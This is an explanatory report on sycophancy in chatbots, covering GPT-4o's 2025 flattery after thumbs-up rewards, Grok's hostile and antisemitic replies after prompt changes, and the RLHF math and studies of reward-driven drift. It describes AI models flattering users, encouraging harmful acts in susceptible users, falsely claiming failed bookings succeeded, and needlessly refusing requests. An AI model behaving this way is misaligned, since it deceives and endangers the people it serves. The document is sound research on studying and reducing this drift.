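Some of the flattery was funny. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Willison (2025) quotes a reply that called a plan to sell poop as a gag gift "genius". But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two explanations, also describes the model validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

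### How thumbs-up clicks weakened the main reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

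An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.08 points toward flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 points with any one change and by 0.04 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, so training makes such replies more likely. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would never see the order reverse. OpenAI has not said whether memory and fresher data acted through the reward at all, only that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

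OpenAI still considers the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as a low star rating probably did at Chai. But users also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the company had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

It is unclear how new this use of the clicks was. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of shaping the model, while the longer one calls it an additional reward signal introduced in this update. These descriptions could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently, such as to choose training examples. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used them as a reward signal before, since it had been collecting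 them for years.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally had good results. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that told an ordinary user that a bad plan was brilliant would pass them.

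The A/B tests had a different weakness. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, and training on those clicks teaches a model to flatter, a test that counts the same clicks will record an improvement. The tests showed that OpenAI had raised its score on a proxy for what users needed, but they couldn't show that the proxy no longer matched those needs.

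In its shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. But HH also did well on daily return visits, so a company that judged long-term satisfaction by retention might still have chosen it. The people who complained in April may also have differed from the average user, and the average user may have liked the new version and said nothing.

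People noticed the problem before the release. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model in a "vibe check", and some said this one felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than these opinions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

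### What OpenAI changed and what it kept private

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' judgment more weight, to consider an opt-in trial where users could give direct feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

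The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. If OpenAI introduced the reward for clicks only in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases in 2025 of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. HH was available for only about five days, so it can't explain cases that developed over weeks or months. The cases also don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

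OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight each reward signal had, what the primary signal measured, how many people took part in the A/B tests or how large HH's lead was. It calls its explanation an "early assessment". An obvious check is to train the same model with and without the reward for clicks and compare how much each version flatters. If OpenAI did this, it has not released the results, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment that the clicks mattered.

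### Grok's July replies and xAI's explanation

People on X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On July 4, 2025, Elon Musk, who owned both X and xAI, announced that Grok had improved significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's published system prompt now told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. Another update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7.

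The next day, Grok responded to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Grok linked Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism". Grok also named Hitler as the best historical figure to deal with the problem and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the replies after about 16 hours.

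Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation that xAI posted late that Friday. The update had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which of them cause a problem. It blamed three instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
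- It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make replies engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and said it would publish the new prompt. It also tested the repaired version on simulations of the threads that had triggered the failure. xAI says it normally tests Grok's prompt on a range of typical X users before a release, but it has not said whether it ran those tests with the old instructions in place.

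xAI said that the fault did not lie in the underlying language model, and nobody has reported that it trained Grok on likes or replies before the episode. An operator can therefore get a chatbot to echo its audience without collecting any approval signal. By the same token, the episode isn't drift in the strict sense, because no recorded reactions selected the hostile replies.

Another line told Grok to reflect the tone of the post, so the episode also doesn't show that a chatbot told only to be engaging will mirror a post's tone without being told to. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so we can't tell how much each line contributed. Audience reactions may still have contributed indirectly. Grok learned partly from posts on X, which many people write to win likes, so its examples of engaging replies may have included many hostile ones.

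### Other explanations for Grok's behavior

Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which puts much of the blame on the users who provoked it. The historian Angus Johnston disputed that Grok had simply been manipulated, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Czopek describes the Steinberg post as attacking the dead children, not Jews. Copying its tone could explain why Grok's replies were hostile, but the antisemitism had to come from other posts in the thread, from Grok's training or from elsewhere in its instructions.

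Another explanation is that xAI had been pushing Grok to the right. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes an experiment in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from an opinion survey, using system prompts xAI had given it at different times. By July 11, changes to the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly on government and the economy. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, but the experiment did not test whether they would also make it praise Hitler.

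The timing gives some support to both explanations. The instruction about politically incorrect claims was in place by July 6, but the wave of extremist replies came after the update on the night of July 7, as one would expect if the update caused them. But Daily Dot reported that people had found strange replies dating back to July 5. xAI removed the instruction after the episode and restored it on July 15, but this wasn't a clean test of the instruction's effect because the company had rebuilt the system in between.

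These explanations are compatible. One of the three lines xAI blamed concerns political correctness, not engagement. The instruction to match the thread might have made Grok hostile, while the political instructions and the posts it had learned from might have influenced whom it attacked.

### Private chats and public threads

ChatGPT's old system prompt contained a line much like Grok's, instructing the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". Willison found it by comparing leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The replacement included instructions to be honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the problem, but the company later said that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause. Others observed that the line had been in the prompt long before the flattery began.

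Such an instruction has different effects depending on who is in the conversation. In a private chat, the model adapts to one person, who is often looking for help or encouragement. Grok usually enters an argument already under way. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests and replies, found that 79.8% of requests were replies within existing threads. Matching the tone there can mean copying a hostile stranger, and the reply may please the person who tagged Grok while attacking someone else.

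Public replies are also easier for outsiders to check. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts about Hitler and share screenshots of them, but flattery in a private chat stays hidden unless the user recognizes it as flattery and publishes it.

The repairs differed too. xAI could delete the instructions it blamed, but OpenAI had changed the model's weights, so it used a new prompt only as a stopgap while it replaced the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts have less effect than changes in training. A few lines did change Grok's behavior dramatically, but that may be because it is easier to bring out a behavior the model has already learned than to suppress one that training has made habitual.

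The evidence that audiences wanted the behavior is also much stronger for ChatGPT. HH won a comparison with other versions, while Grok's replies generally drew little response. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. Grok's replies received an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human replies in the same threads. In *Asking Grok*, the median reply got 44 impressions and no likes. These figures suggest that telling a chatbot to be engaging doesn't make it engaging, though they cover Grok's replies in general, and the notorious ones in July may have done far better.

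Toxic replies were rare in Migliarini and colleagues' collection. A classifier flagged 366, or 0.09% of Grok's responses, though X may have deleted the worst ones before the researchers could collect them. The researchers read the flagged replies and found that Grok was often playing a character at a user's request or copying the user's tone. In one thread, a user swore at Grok, and Grok swore back while correctly explaining why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water.

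ChatGPT also adapts to a thread. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that replies written with ChatGPT's help aligned with the political slant of the content they answered, rather than with the position of the person replying. Grok's old instructions may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency.

### Evidence from later models

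In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In offline tests, sycophancy scores fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures could overstate the improvement if OpenAI used the same kind of score for training and testing, because the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the score detects.

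*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit, found a similar improvement by another method. A language model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or grand scientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios and graded every answer. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation and support for delusions, among other things. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The two human graders agreed only moderately, although the main results held with either grader's scores. The audit tested a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew in April.

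The same audit found that chatbots can behave differently in the app than through the API, a connection for software developers. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper than typing into the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed less, so an API test would have exaggerated the difference between the two models. When the audit team retested one API model two months later, its behavior had reversed.

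OpenAI remained under pressure to please its users. After some complained that GPT-5 felt cold, the company made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". In its announcement, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

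Publicity about the July episode at xAI changed what the company's next model said, through web search and without any further training. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). When someone asked for its surname, the model sometimes searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. Willison reports that xAI responded by telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

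Grok 4.1, from November 2025, is a closer parallel to GPT-4o. xAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style and personality, and xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred it to the previous version in 64.78% of blind comparisons. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports sycophancy rates from a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. The rate rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not, even though xAI says it trained the model to be less sycophantic.

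Users again preferred a more sycophantic model, but they may have liked it for other reasons, such as its livelier writing. We also can't attribute the increase in sycophancy to users' approval, because the model card lists human feedback as only one of several sources of reward, and xAI also used other AI models to grade the style and personality of the model's answers. The test also measures deference to a wrong answer, which is different from echoing a hostile thread.

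By April 2026, xAI was using a language model during training to check answers for harmful tendencies, including sycophancy, and lowering the reward for answers that showed them, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-5. Both companies now use an additional automated score to counteract the side effects of their other rewards, so the result depends on how accurately that score measures sycophancy and how much weight it gets.

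## How training on human preferences produces sycophancy

Outsiders can't check how much thumbs-up clicks contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but researchers have worked out mathematically when such a reward makes a model more agreeable. They have also tested parts of this explanation on models whose training they could control or inspect.

### How a small reward becomes a large change

In RLHF, a developer wants answers with high predicted scores but doesn't want the model to lose what it already does well. Training therefore maximizes

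average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Meta used a similar target for its ad-writing model. The distance between the new model and the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is 0 if the model hasn't changed. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits, the unit used with base-2 logarithms. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a small β permits a large change.

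At the best possible solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. This means that reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use as their starting point:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

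Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power of x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user says something false, and the starting model is equally likely to agree or disagree. Agreement earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1.

1. The extra reward divided by β is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.39.
2. The odds were 1 to 1 and become 7.39 to 1.
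3. The probability of agreement is now 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%.

The new model is 0.33 nats away from the original. If disagreement gets a reward of 0, the new model's average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original is 0.143, compared with 0.100 for the original model and 0.131 for a model that always agrees.

A reward gap of 0.2 reflects only a weak preference. Under the formula Meta used to link ad scores to choices, raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. With β = 1, the model would also agree 55% of the time. That would rise to 88% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05.

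The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the same reward and β = 0.1, a model that agreed 1% of the time would rise to 7%, and one that agreed 90% of the time would rise to 98.5%. The change is largest when the starting model agrees only some of the time. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training has little to amplify in a model that already gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

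### When agreement grows

A real model can agree or disagree in many ways, which earn different rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given question, training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher over the starting model's agreeing answers than over its disagreeing ones. When training is weak, comparing the plain average rewards gives the same result. When training is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others.

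Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and get a reward of 0.2 each. The other half agree with the user. One in ten of these is so charming that it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, so agreement averages only 0.1. With β = 1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 49%. With β = 0.1, each charming answer has a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, and agreement rises to 99.7%. A developer would therefore see sycophancy fall slightly under gentle training, then rise to nearly all answers under harder training with the same reward.

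The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

### How far best-of-n selection can move a model

Best-of-n selection has no β, so the number of candidates determines how strongly it favors high rewards. To derive the limit on its effect, we rank all the answers a model might give by reward and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

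1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n candidates falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹, the slope of uⁿ.
3. The distance from the starting model is the average logarithm of this factor, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).
4. For the winning answer, the average of log u is −1/n, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

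For n = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats. It is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only about 10 for the 60,000 candidates in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. The derivation assumes that the model practically never produces the same answer twice. When the model often repeats answers, the real distance is smaller. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n selection returns the worse answer only if all n candidates are the worse one, which happens 1 time in 16 with four candidates. The better answer therefore appears 94% of the time, and the distance is 0.46 nats. With any number of candidates, the distance cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

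If the reward model always prefers the answer that agrees with the user, picking the best of four, as Chai did, raises agreement from 50% to 94%. A short distance in nats can therefore correspond to a large change in behavior. The limit gives more protection against rare behavior. If a model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, picking from four candidates can raise that to about 4% at most.

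### What raters and reward models prefer

This leads to sycophancy only if agreement earns a higher reward. The best-known early evidence that it does comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted which answer the raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

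The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so some of their mistakes may reflect ignorance more than a preference for flattery.

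When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often when Anthropic used the reward model to train it with reinforcement learning.

Differences between questions could explain such mixed results. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n selection) made the model more sycophantic as n grew, and on the others it made the model less so. Because the researchers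 had instructed the model to agree or disagree, its answers may differ from the ones it would give without that instruction.

How much raters favor agreement also depends on where the ratings come from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement overall, but the datasets differed widely on false moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement does harm. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Anthropic's data, which came from paid workers playing the role of users, the difference was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values with annotators from five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

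Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the datasets also differ in topics and instructions, which could explain the result too. If the idea is right, thumbs-up clicks from users are an especially risky reward, since the person clicking usually wrote the prompt.

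### Why people rate flattering advice highly

The published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

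People whose chatbot took their side in the live chat rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were about 1.5 to 3 times as large in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

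Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value replies that let them go on thinking well of themselves. Many participants mistook agreement for neutrality and called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which would make it harder for a reader to notice that it was missing.

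Whether the replies sounded warm or mechanical did not significantly affect how much they changed people's judgments. People trusted replies more when they thought a human had written them, but were not influenced more by them than by replies they thought came from an AI. Making a chatbot gush less or labelling it as AI would therefore probably not be enough to stop its replies from swaying people's judgments.

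The experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some people in the live chat may also have been right about their quarrels. But RLHF raters also choose between answers without knowing the other side of the story, so the quality ratings are good evidence of what a reward model would learn from those raters.

### Flattery aimed at the users who reward it

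The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, training can teach a model to treat some people differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

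In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some were susceptible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from clues in their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not say that they were gullible. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

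This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users were susceptible, a model that manipulated all of them and nobody else would misbehave in only 2% of conversations. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does show that a model's earlier safety training may not prevent harmful behavior. The starting model rarely behaved this way, but the behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. This may be partly because each round builds on the last. If each round multiplies the odds of a behavior by 7.39, as in the worked example, a behavior that starts at 1% reaches 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three.

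### Sycophancy from other parts of training

Before preference training, a chatbot learns to predict ordinary text and then, usually, to imitate sample conversations. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average scores in percent on three tests: whether the model gives up a correct answer under pressure, whether it sides with a user's stated opinion, and whether it flatters or avoids criticism when giving advice. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

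| Test | Model | Text prediction | Imitation | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
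| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training lowered the sycophancy score as often as it raised it. When it did raise the score, the average increase was 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify and did not use human approval.

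The sample conversations may be a more important source of sycophancy. The models trained on roughly 7 to 43 times as many examples during imitation as during preference training. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and in all three models the four datasets that activated it most came from the imitation stage. But larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of those conversations, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly.

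These results fit the reweighting formula, which allows training to reduce agreement when the reward favors correction, but they count against the idea that preference training usually creates sycophancy where there was none. They may not hold for larger models, or for companies that train more heavily on less carefully chosen signals.

AI judges can also reward agreement, even when no humans rate the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges applying them tended to favor sycophancy. Claude wrote the grading instructions for each value, and one set rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judges' scores. On average, copies trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared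 with 36.9% for copies trained to oppose them and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

### Training against sycophancy

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement:

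λ = β × log(average of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

If the correcting answers already have the higher average, no penalty is needed. In the first worked example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the extra reward for agreeing. In the example with the charming answers, λ is 0.57 even though agreement earned less reward on average, so a developer who looked only at average rewards would have added no penalty.

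Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Such a penalty requires a program that can recognize agreement with a false claim, even when the agreement is only implied. Training may still reinforce any agreement the program misses. The penalty in Shapira and colleagues' formula also only keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before preference training. Yang and colleagues' models already sided with the user's opinion about 80 to 92% of the time before that training, so the penalty would leave most of their sycophancy in place.

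Changing how answers are scored can reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it, the selected answers were less sycophantic. But better scoring can't select a truthful answer if the model never produces one. When they instructed a model to be sycophantic and selected from 4,096 of its answers, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal reward model that always ranked truthful answers higher still chose a sycophantic answer for about 25%.

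Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

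OpenAI directly rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy scores, which seems to have worked better. But OpenAI also made other changes to how it trained GPT-5, so that reward may not account for all of the improvement over GPT-4o.

### Rates in recent models

Recent models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The models gave it at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models among the lowest. Companies routinely train such models on human preferences, so the lowest rates suggest that a model can be trained this way and still show very little sycophancy, at least on this test. The rates don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use, because the messages were meant to be difficult.

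The models did worst with the users who most needed correction, those whose messages suggested they were not open to disagreement. The average rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for users whose messages suggested they were open to it.

When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points without any further training. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect. These results support OpenAI's remark that memory can make sycophancy worse, although a real chatbot's memories are often patchier than these profiles.

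Cheng and colleagues found higher rates on personal advice in a somewhat older group of 11 models. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, excluding replies that took no clear position.

Reducing sycophancy can make a model too negative. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses that discourage users too much. A test that counts only unwarranted agreement would show only the improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader has a separate label for strongly challenging a valid claim, but their headline rates leave it out.

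## Where the drifts match and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Its last column rates the evidence that the approval signal caused the drift, which is often weaker than the evidence that the drift occurred. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the one new case, Meta's tuning of the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

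| Case | Signal | Who gives it | What does the selecting | What changes | Observed drift | Evidence that the signal caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aitana López | Followers' responses, brands' spending | Followers, advertisers | A weekly team meeting | Story, look, photos | Invented life, sexualized look | Weak: makers' interviews |
| Emily Hart | Views, replays, subscriptions | Instagram users, Fanvue subscribers | One operator | Captions, clip format | Divisive politics, clips made to be replayed | Weak: one operator's account |
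| Doublespeed | Views, likes, comments, shares | TikTok users | Software, with some human editing | Templates, perhaps weights | Disguised advertising | Weak: the founder recommends it anyway |
| Chai | Further messages, requests for a replacement | Users | Reward model | Choice of reply | Unknown, since nobody reported what the replies said | Strong for longer chats, none for drift |
| Zurich Reddit bots | Deltas | Authors of posts | Fine-tuning on past winners, then a model as judge | Weights, choice of reply | Invented identities | Weak: the instructions allowed them |
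| El and Zou's models | Choices between two texts | Simulated readers | Fine-tuning on winners | Weights | More false or harmful statements in most tests | Moderate for Qwen's social media posts, weak elsewhere |
| Upworthy headline models | Clicks | Real readers | Preference training | Weights | Clickbait | Strong |
| Simulated therapy users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Simulated users | Reinforcement learning | Weights | Harmful encouragement for susceptible users | Strong within the simulation |
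| Meta AI | Heart emojis | Users | Reward models | Weights | Unprompted goodbyes | Strong: a comparison model had no heart reward |
| Meta's characters | Rankings, plus some user reactions | Trained annotators, users | Reward models | Weights | More emojis in some versions | Moderate: several things changed at once |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other rewards | ChatGPT users | Reinforcement learning, then A/B tests | Weights | Flattery | Moderate: OpenAI's own assessment |
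| Grok, July 2025 | None known | Nobody | Nobody | Instructions | Hostile and antisemitic replies | None |

Meta's characters link the two groups most closely, because they are both synthetic personas and language models trained with RLHF. Meta set out to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch did so in week-long tests. Needless refusals of real users' requests also fell, from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. Annotators had looked for and corrected such refusals, so approval alone doesn't explain the improvement. Still, tuning a persona on human reactions can make it better for its audience as well as worse.

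### Likely matches

Personas and chatbots both tend to tell people what suits their identity. Emily Hart's captions repeated her followers' politics, and the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed more when they had a profile of the user. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the engineer Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin, an industry insider, on how this can happen. Parakhin's team planned to let users see the profiles that a chatbot's memory had built of them, but hid the profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Parakhin gave this episode as the reason for "extreme sycophancy RLHF". This is one person's recollection, but it describes a developer responding to its audience much as Sam did.

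Conversations also tend to last longer after flattering or intimate messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it analyzed, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. They also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or attributed grand significance to something. Perhaps people who talk longer are more likely to reach such topics. A reward model trained on continued conversation would favor these messages anyway, because it learns which replies precede long conversations, whether or not they cause them.

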